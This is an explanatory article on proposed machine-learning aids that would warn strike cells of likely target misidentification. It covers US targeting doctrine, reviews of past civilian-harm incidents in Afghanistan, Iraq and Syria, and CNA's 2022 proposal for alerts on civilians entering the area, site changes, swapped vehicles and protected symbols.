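# Decision aids that warn of likely misidentification before a military strike

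## How a strike is decided and where a check could enter

A checking aid is software that examines a proposed military target for signs of error and warns the people deciding whether to attack it. It does not propose targets and cannot block a strike. Armed forces sometimes attack civilians or a civilian object in the belief that they are a military target, an error called misidentification. To help prevent it, some analysts have suggested building checking aids with machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples. An aid would warn the strike cell, the team that gathers evidence on a target, decides whether to attack it and directs the attack. What a warning could change depends on the stage of this process at which it arrives, and the published procedures of the US armed forces describe these stages.

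### From first report to weapon release

Suppose an informant reports that an armed group keeps rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town. In *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on joint targeting, the process starts with nomination, which means proposing a person, vehicle or building as a target. The nomination opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages that hold the intelligence, planning and legal information on the warehouse.

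Analysts then fill the folder. Loren Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, describes this work in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025). IHL is international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. According to Voss, basic development locates and describes the target. Intermediate development adds what the target does for the enemy, what destroying it should achieve, and which sources support all this. Each kind of source has its own limits. A photograph records one moment and cannot show the inside of the warehouse. Video misses whatever lies outside the frame. An intercepted call reveals what the speaker believes, which may be false, and an informant may be lying.

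The next step is target vetting, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff make optional. Agencies across the US intelligence community review whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate and current. Because vetting every target would strain the agencies, the Joint Chiefs intend it for targets that the commander thinks carry a high risk of mischaracterisation, or that may serve both military and civilian purposes. The agencies' findings do not limit the commander's authority to attack. Since this outside review depends on somebody already suspecting that the target might be something else, a target that has been confidently misidentified can be attacked without it.

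The legal review, which doctrine calls validation, applies to every target. A board or similar body asks whether the warehouse fits the commander's objectives and whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that say when forces may fight. Staff lawyers advise and can press analysts on the strength of the evidence, but the legal question is about the target as the folder describes it, so a flour warehouse described as a rocket store could pass. Once validated, the target goes on a list from which commanders nominate targets for a given period, a separate step from the earlier nomination.

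Planners then choose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage, which is the harm to civilians from an attack on a military target. The method has five levels, each more refined than the last, and accounts for the type of weapon, the angle of attack and nearby buildings. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction since replaced by a later version, called for supporting imagery no more than 90 days old. A commander could extend this to 180 days if intelligence showed no sign of change in the civilian objects around the target. The instruction also reworded its first question to make clear that identifying the target is not primarily the damage analyst's job. Voss points out that if analysts have wrongly marked a neighbouring house as part of a military compound, the estimate leaves the house out. A low estimate of civilian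 harm is therefore not evidence that the target has been correctly identified.

The commander approves a prioritised list of targets. If the expected collateral damage exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. This safeguard has the same gap, because the collateral damage estimate for a misidentified target can be too low to move the decision above the lower command.

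The last review takes place during the mission. Staff check that the target still matters to the plan and that its location is correct, and the people controlling the attack keep watching for changes up to and during the engagement.

### When there is less time

Suppose instead that a drone crew sees men carry long crates out of the warehouse and drive off with them in a truck. Nobody has a folder on the truck. US doctrine calls a planned strike deliberate targeting and a strike on a target like this truck dynamic targeting. A dynamic strike may leave minutes for review, rather than the days a planned one may allow.

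Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In the first three, sensors detect the truck, confirm what and where it is, and follow it. If they lose it, the crew will probably have to identify it again. The fourth step includes validating the target, estimating the damage, choosing a weapon and approving the strike. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can take a target from detection to attack with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a "much abbreviated" process of coordination and approval. Doctrine calls for the same general standard of care in both kinds of strike, though it acknowledges that there may be less information on a dynamic target. Voss writes that the intelligence for a dynamic strike gets a quicker check and that there may be no chance to ask for more.

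According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, whether a target is planned or dynamic depends on when it turns up relative to the plan, so it is a mistake to think of buildings as planned targets and vehicles as dynamic ones. A building reported this morning can be a dynamic target this afternoon. Planned targets also go through the six steps on the day of the attack, but for them the steps mostly confirm earlier decisions, some of which may rest on old evidence.

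### What the process calls certain, and what it calls civilian

Positive identification is the judgement that an object is what the attackers think it is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define it as identification from observed characteristics, such as a vehicle's appearance or its electronic emissions. The definition sets no minimum probability. Commanders speak of being "reasonably certain", while US intelligence analysts use a scale on which "likely" can mean 55 per cent. Voss warns that the two vocabularies invite misunderstanding. A checking aid that reported a probability would add a third way of expressing certainty.

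A pattern of life is a surveillance record of who uses a place or vehicle, when and how. A week of watching the warehouse might show that labourers sleep there on weeknights. Without such a record, analysts can instead use population density tables, which give a typical number of people for a type of activity but no information specific to this warehouse.

The no-strike list is a database of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. It protects a site only if it lists the site in the right location. During NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Voss cites the official inquiry's finding that none of the databases used for checking had the embassy in the right place.

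The embassy bombing was a misidentification. In the same campaign, NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge in Serbia, correctly identified as part of a supply network, and hit a passenger train that was trying to cross it. The harm to the passengers was collateral damage. Read literally, the official US definition of collateral damage covers both cases, because it includes any unintended harm to people or objects that are not lawful targets. Here the term covers only cases like the train, because the two call for different remedies. A smaller bomb or a different hour might have spared the train, but neither would have corrected the mistake about what the embassy was.

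Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. A strike cell that expects rockets interprets crates as rocket crates and labourers as guards. Voss adds that people also tend to accept or reject evidence of doubtful accuracy wholly, so the doubt disappears from their later reasoning. Research on such biases suggests that knowing about them is not enough to overcome them, which is one reason to want a check that does not depend on the analyst's vigilance. *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024) lists poor communication and a weak grasp of civilian surroundings as problems alongside bias.

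### Nominating and checking

Most public discussion of AI in targeting concerns software that helps find and attack targets. The leading American example is the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, describes it in detail. Maven grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project, and its main software contractor is the data company Palantir. It gathers drone video, satellite images, intercepted signals and other feeds on one map. In 2024 the version used by US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with a yellow box, and users confirm or reject the label. The system can then rank the aircraft or other weapons available for a strike, and a user can order the strike from the same screen.

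The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war in Iran, although staff had presumably prepared many of the targets well before. In an earlier series of exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. CSIS argues that such speed need not reduce rigour, because people still validate the machine's labels. But it gives figures only for speed and staffing, not for wrong identifications, so they don't show whether it is right. Maven has since acquired some checks of its own.

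Nominating software suggests targets for a person to verify, whereas a checking aid searches for reasons to doubt a target that somebody has already proposed. Its output is a flag, a warning attached to the proposed target, ideally with the evidence that prompted it. The strike cell may investigate, drop the target, or override the flag and go ahead with the strike.

The two kinds of software also fail differently. A nominating system can mistakenly add a civilian to the target list who would otherwise not have been there. If a checking aid misses an error, the strike cell is no worse off than it would have been without the aid. But this assumes that nobody became less careful because the aid gave no warning, which is a big assumption.

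In practice, software that nominates targets and aids that warn of misidentification are not fully separate, since the same computer-vision model that picks out trucks for attack could also count children in a yard. An aid that relied on the same model and feeds as the nominating software would tend to repeat its mistakes.

### Where a check could run

Voss recommends several habits for verifying a target: collect a different type of intelligence, consider what else the evidence could fit, compare the target with the no-strike list, and recheck approved targets periodically. The advice is for people, but much of it consists of comparing records, which software can do. The table shows what information an aid would have at each stage.

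| Stage | Data on hand | What a check could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | First report, location, no-strike list | Is there a protected site at or near this location? |
| Building the folder | Images, intercepts, informants' reports, source documents | Do the sources conflict? Do several of them repeat one original report? Has anyone studied civilian use? |
| Vetting and legal review | Intermediate-stage folder, confidence levels, any agency comments | Does another identification fit the evidence? Should this target go to vetting? |
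| Collateral damage estimate | Imagery of the area, functions of nearby buildings, population tables | Has the site changed since the folder's images? |
| Approval | Short brief drawn from the folder, damage estimate | Does the brief leave out doubts that the folder records? |
| Last look | Live video, tracking history, new reports | Is this still the object in the file? Did the sensors lose it at any point? |

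A flag at the folder stage is easy to act on because analysts can request a new image or another week of surveillance, and the target will usually still be there. At the last look, the data are freshest, but the only choices left are to delay, call off the attack or go ahead. In a dynamic strike, nearly everything in the table has to happen at once, so an aid could use only information that other people had already collected.

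Voss notes that commanders' intelligence priorities rarely include civilian objects, so intelligence staff collect less information about the civilian side of an area. Software can report that nobody has studied who uses a warehouse, but it cannot supply the missing surveillance. An aid that treated the lack of records as evidence that the building was empty would increase the risk of misidentification.

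### An invented batch of 1,000 targets

Any aid will sometimes flag a correctly identified target (a false alarm) and sometimes fail to flag a misidentified one (a miss). To see how these errors trade off, suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are misidentified. These figures are invented for illustration and are not an estimate of how often real strike cells err.

Suppose the strike cell has an aid, also invented, that flags 15 of the 20 misidentified targets and one in ten of the correct ones. It raises 113 flags, of which 98 are false alarms, and misses five misidentified targets. A flagged target has about a 13 per cent chance of being misidentified, compared with 2 per cent for the average target, but a strike cell that investigates the flags will still find nothing wrong roughly seven times out of eight. Among the 887 targets without a flag, the chance of misidentification is about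 0.6 per cent, which is low but amounts to five attacks on civilians or civilian objects if all of them go ahead.

Making the aid less sensitive would reduce false alarms but generally increase misses. The share of flags that are justified also depends heavily on how common misidentifications are. If 100 of the 1,000 targets were misidentifications, the same aid would raise 75 justified flags and 90 false alarms, so nearly half of its flags would be justified.

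## What reviews of past strikes show about misidentification

The main reviews of past strikes do not measure how often armed forces attack the wrong target. Reviewers start with strikes that harmed civilians, or allegedly did, and look for the cause. Their figures are shares of those strikes, not of all strikes, so they cannot replace the invented 2 per cent in the batch of 1,000 targets above.

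### A wrong assumption in Afghanistan

The largest collection of cases belongs to CNA, a US research organisation that works mainly for the Navy. Its analysts began by studying friendly fire and moved on to civilian harm during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. By 2022 they had examined about 2,000 incidents, some in Syria, Somalia and Yemen. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes the causes found in these cases.

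Between 2006 and 2008, US and allied forces in Afghanistan took steps to reduce civilian harm, yet the number of incidents kept rising. Lewis and Ilachinski attribute this to the military's mistaken assumption that the harm was collateral damage. CNA's analysts found that in about half of the incidents, the target itself was civilian.

From 2009 the analysts studied incidents during the war, and commanders rewrote their orders on air strikes and checkpoints in response. Civilian harm fell by 20 per cent within a year. That figure covers all kinds of incidents, so it does not show whether misidentifications became rarer.

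CNA divides the causes of civilian harm into misidentification and collateral damage. Misidentification includes misperception, in which civilians' appearance or behaviour looks hostile, and misassociation, in which correct information about a real target is attached to the wrong person, vehicle or place. Collateral damage includes harm that planners expected and accepted, harm to civilians whose presence nobody had noticed, and harm from weapon effects that nobody had predicted. Unpredicted effects include bombs that miss and secondary explosions of fuel or munitions at the target. In most cases CNA reviewed, the attackers had not expected to harm any civilians.

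Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Larry Lewis of CNA wrote for the US Joint Staff, describes an early case of misperception. On 1 July 2002, after US aircraft had observed fire from the ground, the crew of an American AC-130 gunship attacked a group of people at Deh Rawud in central Afghanistan in self-defence. The group turned out to be a wedding party. According to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016), US troops had particular trouble judging who showed "hostile intent", and these judgements were a major reason they caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq.

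A checking aid cannot help with some misperceptions. At checkpoints, soldiers shone green lasers at approaching cars to warn the drivers. Some drivers took green to mean go, and soldiers fired on them when they did not stop. Software would have had no target folder to examine and hardly any time for a check. Lewis and Ilachinski recommend road signs and rumble strips.

CNA first recognised misassociation in a friendly-fire case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A pilot linked information about a threat to the wrong place and attacked that place, causing casualties among the friendly troops and civilians there. Misassociation can also build up slowly. For example, a civilian car may replace a combatant's car on a surveillance crew's screen without anyone noticing, or a crew taking over a target from another may look at a slightly different spot and see somebody else. Lewis and Ilachinski say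 this happens because people stop checking whether a target is still the same vehicle once they have labelled it.

### The Pentagon's files on Iraq and Syria

The other main body of evidence comes from the air war against the Islamic State group (ISIS). In *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), the Yale law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan analysed the US military's assessments of alleged civilian casualties between September 2014 and January 2018. Khan sued the Pentagon for the files and received 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments. In 216 of those she received, the assessors had judged the allegation "credible", meaning that the strike more likely than not caused civilian casualties.

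Hathaway, Khan and their assistants read the credible assessments, discussed the patterns they saw and settled on five categories of error. Most of their figures come from Khan's earlier New York Times article, *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021). For that article, the newspaper also visited the sites of 60 credible incidents. At 35 of them, it found the exact point of impact and people who had been there.

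| Category | Share in the Pentagon's files | Share at the sites visited |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentified target | 4% of cases | 17% of cases, nearly a third of deaths and injuries |
| Civilians not detected | A fifth of cases, slightly fewer of the casualties | 37% of cases, nearly three-quarters of deaths and injuries |
| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of deaths and injuries |
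| Civilian entered the area after weapon release | More than half of cases, 10% of casualties | No figure |
| Doubtful judgement that the expected harm was proportionate | At least a quarter of casualties | No figure |

The shares overlap because one strike can go wrong in several ways. They also rest on few cases, since 4 per cent of 216 is about nine strikes and 17 per cent of 35 is about six. The 35 are the cases that reporters managed to reconstruct, and they may not be typical.

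At the visited sites, misidentification was as common in strikes planned long in advance as in hurried ones. About six cases are too few to establish a rate, but they are some evidence that the longer process for planned targets is not enough to catch the error.

### Why the counts differ

CNA's "about half" is for Afghanistan, where American troops were on the ground across much of the country. The Pentagon files' 4 per cent is for Iraq and Syria, where most strikes came from the air with few Americans nearby. The categories also differ. Hathaway and Khan do not divide misidentification into misperception and misassociation, and their second category, undetected civilians, can include strikes that CNA would class as misidentification.

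In July 2016, for instance, US special operations forces bombed three "staging areas" near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar and reported 85 fighters dead. The military later accepted that up to 24 civilians might have been "intermixed" with the fighters. Survivors told Khan that ISIS had not been near the houses, where villagers were sheltering from the fighting, and she counted more than 120 dead civilians. The survivors' account would make Tokhar a case of misidentification rather than collateral damage, as the military's account implies. Khan discusses it as a failure to detect civilians.

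A third explanation is that the military seldom learns of its misidentifications, and this was at issue in the Joint Staff's 2018 review. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the review in late 2017 to study civilian casualties from US air and artillery strikes in the Middle East and Africa since 2015. The study group relied mainly on interviews with the officers who assess casualty reports. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Review of Civilian Casualties resulting from United States operations*, an entry in a database on reparations, reports the group's conclusion that the positive identification process "has sufficient guidance and structure" and does not increase the risk of civilian casualties.

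Two members disagreed in a footnote. They argued that interviews cannot uncover misidentifications because "military personnel are generally unaware of misidentifications when they occur". Because the military had few troops on the ground and strict rules for accepting outside reports, they expected its records to undercount such errors systematically. Analysts writing for Just Security, an online forum on national security law, noted that the report recorded no other internal dissent.

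The table is consistent with the dissenters' reasoning. A crew watching its own video will often see someone walk into view after it has fired a missile, and such cases make up more than half of the credible files. A crew that bombs a family home in the belief that it is a headquarters will see only what it takes to be a destroyed headquarters. Outside reports accounted for 58 per cent of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017, according to the 2018 review, as cited in *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022).

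These sources are not fully independent of each other. Lewis was one of the two dissenters, wrote the 2013 report, co-wrote CNA's 2022 report and worked on the McNerney study. Hathaway and Khan draw on Khan's journalism. The argument that the military undercounts misidentification therefore rests on two bodies of evidence, CNA's incidents and Khan's site visits. Both indicate an undercount, and 4 per cent is very probably too low, but neither is enough to establish a precise replacement figure.

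### What the crews could see

In November 2015, US forces watching a building in Ramadi, Iraq, saw a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into what they took for an ISIS fighting position. They struck the building, killing a child. Reviewers at the air operations centre in Qatar later watched 17 minutes of grainy footage on a 62-inch high-definition television and decided that the object was "a person of small stature", consistent with a child next to an adult.

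The case looks well suited to software because the clue was in the video before the attack. But the reviewers had a better screen and more time than the strike cell, and they were looking for a civilian because somebody had raised the possibility of one. The case also shows how loose the categories are. Hathaway and Khan list it under misidentification, but if the building was a fighting position, the child's death would be collateral damage under CNA's tree.

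Airwars (2023), which monitors civilian harm from air strikes, has been coding the released files and has found that poor video is a recurring factor. Longer observation did not always help. In December 2016 coalition forces watched a building in Raqqa, Syria, for six hours and concluded that the people there had weapons and tactical vests. The people had neither, and the strike killed at least seven civilians. In May 2017 a strike carried out because a car was moving at high speed killed two people. Officials reviewing the footage soon identified them as children.

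Analysts often had little video. Khan found cases in which they ruled out the presence of civilians after a scan as short as 11 seconds. Drones were scarce during the battles for Mosul and Raqqa, and overhead cameras could not show families indoors or shoppers under an awning.

Sometimes better video existed but did not reach the person deciding. On 18 March 2019, during the last battle against ISIS at Baghuz in Syria, a US officer ordered an air strike based on standard-definition drone video. According to Task & Purpose, a military news site that drew on the New York Times's reporting, the officer did not know that a second drone was filming women and children at the scene in high definition. The strike may have killed as many as 64 women and children.

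Other errors had little to do with resolution. In September 2015 an air strike on two houses in Mosul killed four civilians. Targeting staff had identified the site as an ISIS coordination centre, partly because up to seven men stood outside and some of them opened and closed a gate for arriving cars. Nobody saw a weapon, but the reviewers wrote that this would not have seemed unusual because ISIS fighters hid their weapons. By that reasoning, the absence of a visible gun could not weaken the identification, even though the presence of one would have supported it. Hathaway and Khan find the same kind of reasoning in the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, where observers took the careful loading of a car as a sign of a bomb plot.

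### Gaps in the records

The assessments were not designed for studying causes. The forms have no boxes for the factors behind an error, and the few fields for causes or lessons are mostly empty or blacked out. Fewer than 12 per cent of the credible cases led to a full investigation. In all 1,311 assessments, military investigators visited one strike site and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two cases. The unit that carried out a strike often assessed it too. McNerney and colleagues add that investigations vary widely in detail and that commanders usually treat each as a separate event. Even the people involved in an incident often don't see the findings.

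Most allegations received no real investigation. Assessors closed about a quarter of the rejected cases because the report lacked details such as a specific location, and more than half because they could not match the report to a single strike in their logs. The coalition often knew these logs were flawed.

Rejected allegations in these files are unreliable labels for training a checking aid. In January 2017, a strike on an ISIS "foreign fighter headquarters" in Mosul, planned in advance with no expected civilian casualties, hit three family homes and killed 16 people. ISIS buildings down the street were untouched. Assessors watched 82 seconds of video taken after the strike, saw no civilians and rejected the allegation. The Pentagon acknowledged the deaths in September 2020, after years of follow-up by the New York Times. Before then, software trained to treat the military's verdicts as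 correct would have counted this strike as an example of a valid target.

The roughly nine acknowledged misidentifications are also far too few to train a model to recognise such errors in general. The released files cover only strikes that somebody complained about or reported, out of more than 50,000 that US forces carried out in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan over about five years. Without files on uneventful strikes, nobody can check whether a supposed warning sign is just as common among correctly identified targets. Redactions in the released files hide some of the intelligence available to strike cells.

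Errors caught in time are even harder to find. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. The crew did not have to attack at once, so they moved to another angle, saw that the two were children and held fire. Such cases would help designers of checking aids because they show what prompted a useful second look, but casualty databases omit them because nobody was harmed.

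The newest official figures are in the *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) from the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. The report attributes 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries in 2025 to three air strikes in Yemen, but does not explain why any of the strikes harmed civilians. The units involved did not visit the sites or interview witnesses, and another 15 incidents in Yemen have not yet been assessed. For a strike near Saada, a table lists 68 dead and 47 injured, while the text beneath it lists 47 dead and 68 injured.

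### Which errors leave a trace

Misidentification is easiest to trace in the records when the intelligence file was weak. In March 2017 US forces bombed four supposed ISIS sites in Tabqa, Syria. The case for one "headquarters" was a single report from the previous October that an ISIS official had frequented the building. The file included warnings that there was no surveillance video and too little intelligence. The file on a "weapons factory" relied on material ten and 28 months old and recorded that the building had been a bakery and food distribution centre. Software could have picked out the dates, the single source, the written warnings and the factory building's earlier use.

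A decision aid could also flag changes to a target's label. In early 2017, planners were about to bomb a house in Iraq where they believed ISIS fighters slept, when somebody spotted three children on the roof. By the next day, the file had a revised casualty estimate and described the house as a weapons factory. The new description made the house valuable enough to strike without approval from a higher authority. Khan's reporting found that the strike killed twelve civilians, and found no sign of an ISIS target at the point of impact. The sleeping quarters were across the street, undamaged. A program that compared the two versions of the file could have prompted planners to explain what new evidence justified the change.

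An aid could detect misassociation when two records disagree. In February 2017 US forces in Mosul were looking for a dark, heavily armoured car bomb. An air-support coordinator settled on a car that looked green on the video and had no visible armour. A strike on it killed seven people, including a family of four who were fleeing the fighting. An aid could have compared the car with the description. It might also detect a break in the tracking of a vehicle, which is the basis of one alert that CNA proposes. The strike on the three Mosul homes is a harder case. The records would conflict if an informant gave the right address and an analyst plotted the wrong one, but if the informant pointed to the wrong house, every later record would contain the same mistake.

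Whether a decision aid could catch a misperception depends largely on whether contrary evidence exists somewhere in the system. Such evidence existed at Ramadi and Baghuz, and probably also in November 2016, when a special operations task force bombed a supposed explosives factory north of Raqqa. The operators took white bags for ammonium nitrate. After hitting a truck, they also took the flash for a secondary explosion, which helped them win approval to bomb three buildings. Reviewers later found that the flash was a reflection and concluded from six months of images that the site was more likely a cotton gin. If most of those images predated the strike, a search of the archive could have raised doubts about the target before the bombing.

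The case of the men at the gate in Mosul is different, because the strike cell saw correctly what they did but drew the wrong conclusion. An aid could warn of this kind of error only if it had some measure of how often ordinary households behave the same way. It could also report how little video there was, since the reviewers thought more footage might have revealed women and domestic activity.

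Families who stay indoors may leave no trace for surveillance to detect. Drones could have recorded the villagers in Tokhar, because about 200 of them had walked to the same four houses every night for a month, and residents remembered drones overhead for weeks. It is not public whether the drones recorded those walks or whether anyone kept the video.

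## The CNA proposal of 2022 and its successors

CNA's analysts also asked what software could do about the causes of harm they had found. Lewis and Ilachinski's answer, published in February 2022, is still the fullest proposal for checking aids.

Their argument starts from two legal duties. States must not direct attacks at civilians, and they must take all feasible precautions to spare them. Lewis and Ilachinski think the international debate on military AI has concentrated on the first duty, by asking whether AI weapons can tell civilians from combatants, and has neglected the second. In June 2021 six governments, including the United States and Australia, made a similar point at United Nations talks on autonomous weapons and asked for examples of how the technology could reduce the risk to civilians.

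### From causes of harm to types of AI

Lewis and Ilachinski treat AI as a tool for narrow, well-defined problems. They doubt that it could plan an operation that keeps the fighting out of a town, but they think it could look for known warning signs.

Lewis and Ilachinski present two matrices. The first has 26 rows for things armed forces can do to protect civilians and 33 columns for types of AI. A marked cell means that the type of AI could plausibly help with the action. Just over a fifth of the cells are marked. The row for building up a pattern of life for civilians has the most marks, 19. They chose the marks themselves and accept that readers may dispute some of them. The marks do not measure how well any software does the job.

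The second matrix links four leading causes of civilian harm to nine mitigations, and each mitigation to types of AI. One path through it starts with civilians who walk into the target area just before an attack. The mitigation is an alert, and the AI is object detection, which the Pentagon's Project Maven was already using on drone video. The nine mitigations are:

- a fuller civilian pattern of life
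- a collateral damage estimate that takes in the wider surroundings
- target development that does the same
- a choice of weapon that adapts to the risk to civilians
- tactical patience, which means taking time to verify a target when the situation allows
- recognition of protected symbols
- an alert for civilians entering the area
- an alert for changes since the collateral damage estimate
- an alert for misassociation

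Lewis and Ilachinski recommend the last four as starting points. They say little about how the software would work, so the table gives the usual technique for each job.

| Alert | What the software compares | Technique | Main error addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians entering the area | Live video with the people and vehicles already noted | Object detection | Collateral damage |
| Change since the damage estimate | The estimate's images with the latest ones | Change detection | Collateral damage |
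| Swapped vehicle | The vehicle on screen with earlier images of the target | Re-identification | Misassociation |
| Protected symbol | Images of the site with known emblems | Symbol recognition | Misidentification of protected sites |

Lewis and Ilachinski give no error rates for any of these alerts and report no test of the whole scheme in operations. They did apply it on paper to one strike, the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, but they already knew what had gone wrong.

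They also doubted that armed forces would want such aids, because they had seen none seek equipment mainly to protect civilians. Precision-guided bombs, a common example of protective technology, do not help when the target is misidentified. In *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (2023), the law professor Margulies argued that states already have a legal duty to make systemic efforts of this kind. The law judges individual planners by what was feasible with the equipment and intelligence they had. A strike cell with poor video can therefore kill civilians without breaking the law, even if the state could easily have provided better video. Margulies places the responsibility on the state, which must take "constant care" to spare civilians, though how it does so depends on its resources.

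### Civilians entering the area

Drone operators often zoom in on the target just before an attack, so they don't see people approaching from the side. Crews in Afghanistan learned to switch to a wider view before deciding to fire. For the first alert, the aid would monitor the surroundings automatically with an object detector, which draws a box around each object in an image and gives it a label, such as "person", and a confidence score. The aid would flag any person or vehicle that was not there before.

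The area to watch is much larger than the area the weapon will damage. In the 30 seconds a missile might take to arrive, someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 45 metres, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers more than 400. An aid that monitored only the blast area would therefore often give its warning too late. But on a city street, most people within 400 metres of the target would never come near it, so flagging them all would raise constant false alarms.

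A wider view also makes people harder to detect. If the operator zooms out until the frame covers an area four times as wide and high, each person takes up a sixteenth as many pixels. A second camera, if available, could keep the wide view.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) states that the best models often outperform people on specific image tasks when the new images closely match the training data. Performance can fall quickly when conditions differ. The military results that the paper and CNA mention are for identifying equipment. Ukraine's Avengers system, for example, identifies 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, and Chinese developers have reported 92 per cent accuracy in identifying targets such as US aircraft on runways. Neither figure helps much in estimating how often a detector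 would notice a child beside a wall.

The alert cannot help civilians who are already indoors, and it helps those who appear after the weapon's release only if the crew can still steer the weapon away.

This alert mainly addresses collateral damage because it assumes the target has been identified correctly. But new arrivals can also be evidence about what the target is. Children on the roof of a supposed barracks are a reason to check whether it is a barracks. For the Iraqi house that planners relabelled a weapons factory, a flag that only added three children to the damage estimate might not have prevented the strike. The flag would be more useful if it prompted a check of whether the newcomers fit the target's description.

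### Changes since the damage estimate

A collateral damage estimate describes a site at one moment, but the attack may come days or weeks later. Lewis and Ilachinski found no standard process or tool for checking for changes in between that would affect the expected harm.

Change-detection software first aligns the old and new images so that each point on the ground matches. It then looks for differences and tries to discard irrelevant ones, such as those caused by shadows, seasonal vegetation or camera angle. The remaining difference might be a few extra cars outside a building, which is Lewis and Ilachinski's example of a detail that people under pressure could overlook.

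False alarms are likely in a town under bombardment, because nearly everything there changes from week to week. Misses are likely too, because a family can move into an empty house at night and leave no visible sign. Lewis and Ilachinski warn against assuming that civilians flee from fighting, since in some confirmed cases families hid in buildings in areas of heavy combat.

A deeper limitation is that the software only looks for changes since an earlier image, so it can miss a target that was misidentified from the start. Analysts mistook three family homes in Mosul for an ISIS headquarters. A second image of the homes would probably have shown no important change, and the strike cell might then have taken the absence of a flag as confirmation. It would be safer for the software to report "no visible change since 3 March" than to mark the target as clear.

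The damage estimate is a weak baseline. It relies on a standard statistical model of where people are, but war disrupts their routines, and Lewis and Ilachinski note that nobody adjusts the model based on actual results.

Change detection could sometimes help with misidentification. Lewis and Ilachinski mention a warehouse that has become a religious centre. The walls look the same, but crowds now arrive at set times, so a series of images might reveal the new use even though a single pair would not. The aid would also have to compare its findings with the description in the target folder, which CNA did not propose.

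### A vehicle swapped for another

Only the third of the four alerts directly addresses misassociation. The software would keep checking whether a vehicle is still the one the crew identified.

Re-identification software converts each image of a vehicle into a list of numbers describing its appearance. It is trained to produce similar lists for images of the same vehicle and different lists for images of different vehicles. The aid would store the list made when the vehicle was identified and compare it with new ones, especially after the vehicle had passed under trees or a bridge. If the similarity fell below a threshold, the aid would give a warning.

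Two white cars of the same model may be indistinguishable from high above, in which case the software would miss a swap between them. It could also report a swap that didn't happen, because one car can look different after it turns a corner into the shade. The chance of a false alarm grows with repeated comparisons. Suppose the software wrongly reports a swap in 2 per cent of comparisons, and a drone follows the right car through 20 interruptions. If the errors are independent, there is about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm. A stricter threshold for raising flags would reduce that chance but miss more real swaps.

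Besides checking a target's appearance, the aid could check whether it still has the same "intelligence signature", as Lewis and Ilachinski suggest. For example, if an intercepted phone first led the crew to the car, the aid could check whether the phone and the car are still moving together. When one crew hands a target over to another, the aid could compare the coordinates and images on the two screens. This comparison is simpler than recognising a car after an hour's drive, and it addresses a type of mix-up that CNA found in real cases.

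No such check can correct a mistake made at the start. If the crew picked the wrong car, the software will follow that car and report a match each time.

### Protected symbols

Lewis and Ilachinski consider symbol recognition probably the most straightforward of their nine mitigations. A detector would search images of the site for emblems such as the red cross and red crescent, and warn the operator or the chain of command. It would back up crews who miss an emblem because they are concentrating on a supposed threat.

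Crews miss emblems partly because many targeting cameras work in infrared, which records heat and not colour. CNA repeated this concern in a short paper of February 2023, noting that modern battlefield sensors make coloured symbols less likely to be seen. Software that uses the same camera has the same difficulty. A painted cross may still stand out if the red and white surfaces give off different amounts of heat, but an aid should not depend on that difference. Daylight images taken earlier with an ordinary camera would be a better source. A worn or damaged emblem may go unrecognised in either kind of image.

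*A next generation protective emblem* (2024) suggests changing the emblem instead, so that sensors working at different frequencies could detect it. It also considers encryption and authentication to prevent misuse.

The main objection to relying on emblems is that they can be misused, for example if an armed group paints a red crescent on an ammunition store. A real hospital can also lose its protection in some circumstances. Lewis and Ilachinski therefore want the software to report the emblem and leave the legal judgement to people.

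Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, had already answered this objection when they proposed a weapon that would itself abort an attack on a protected symbol. They replied in part that the Red Cross could help identify false emblems. They also wanted the weapon to respond only to unexpected emblems, because the people planning the attack should already have dealt with any they knew about. A checking aid could follow the same rule and flag an emblem only if the target folder does not mention it. That would prevent repeated warnings about a site the lawyers had already considered, but it assumes they considered it properly.

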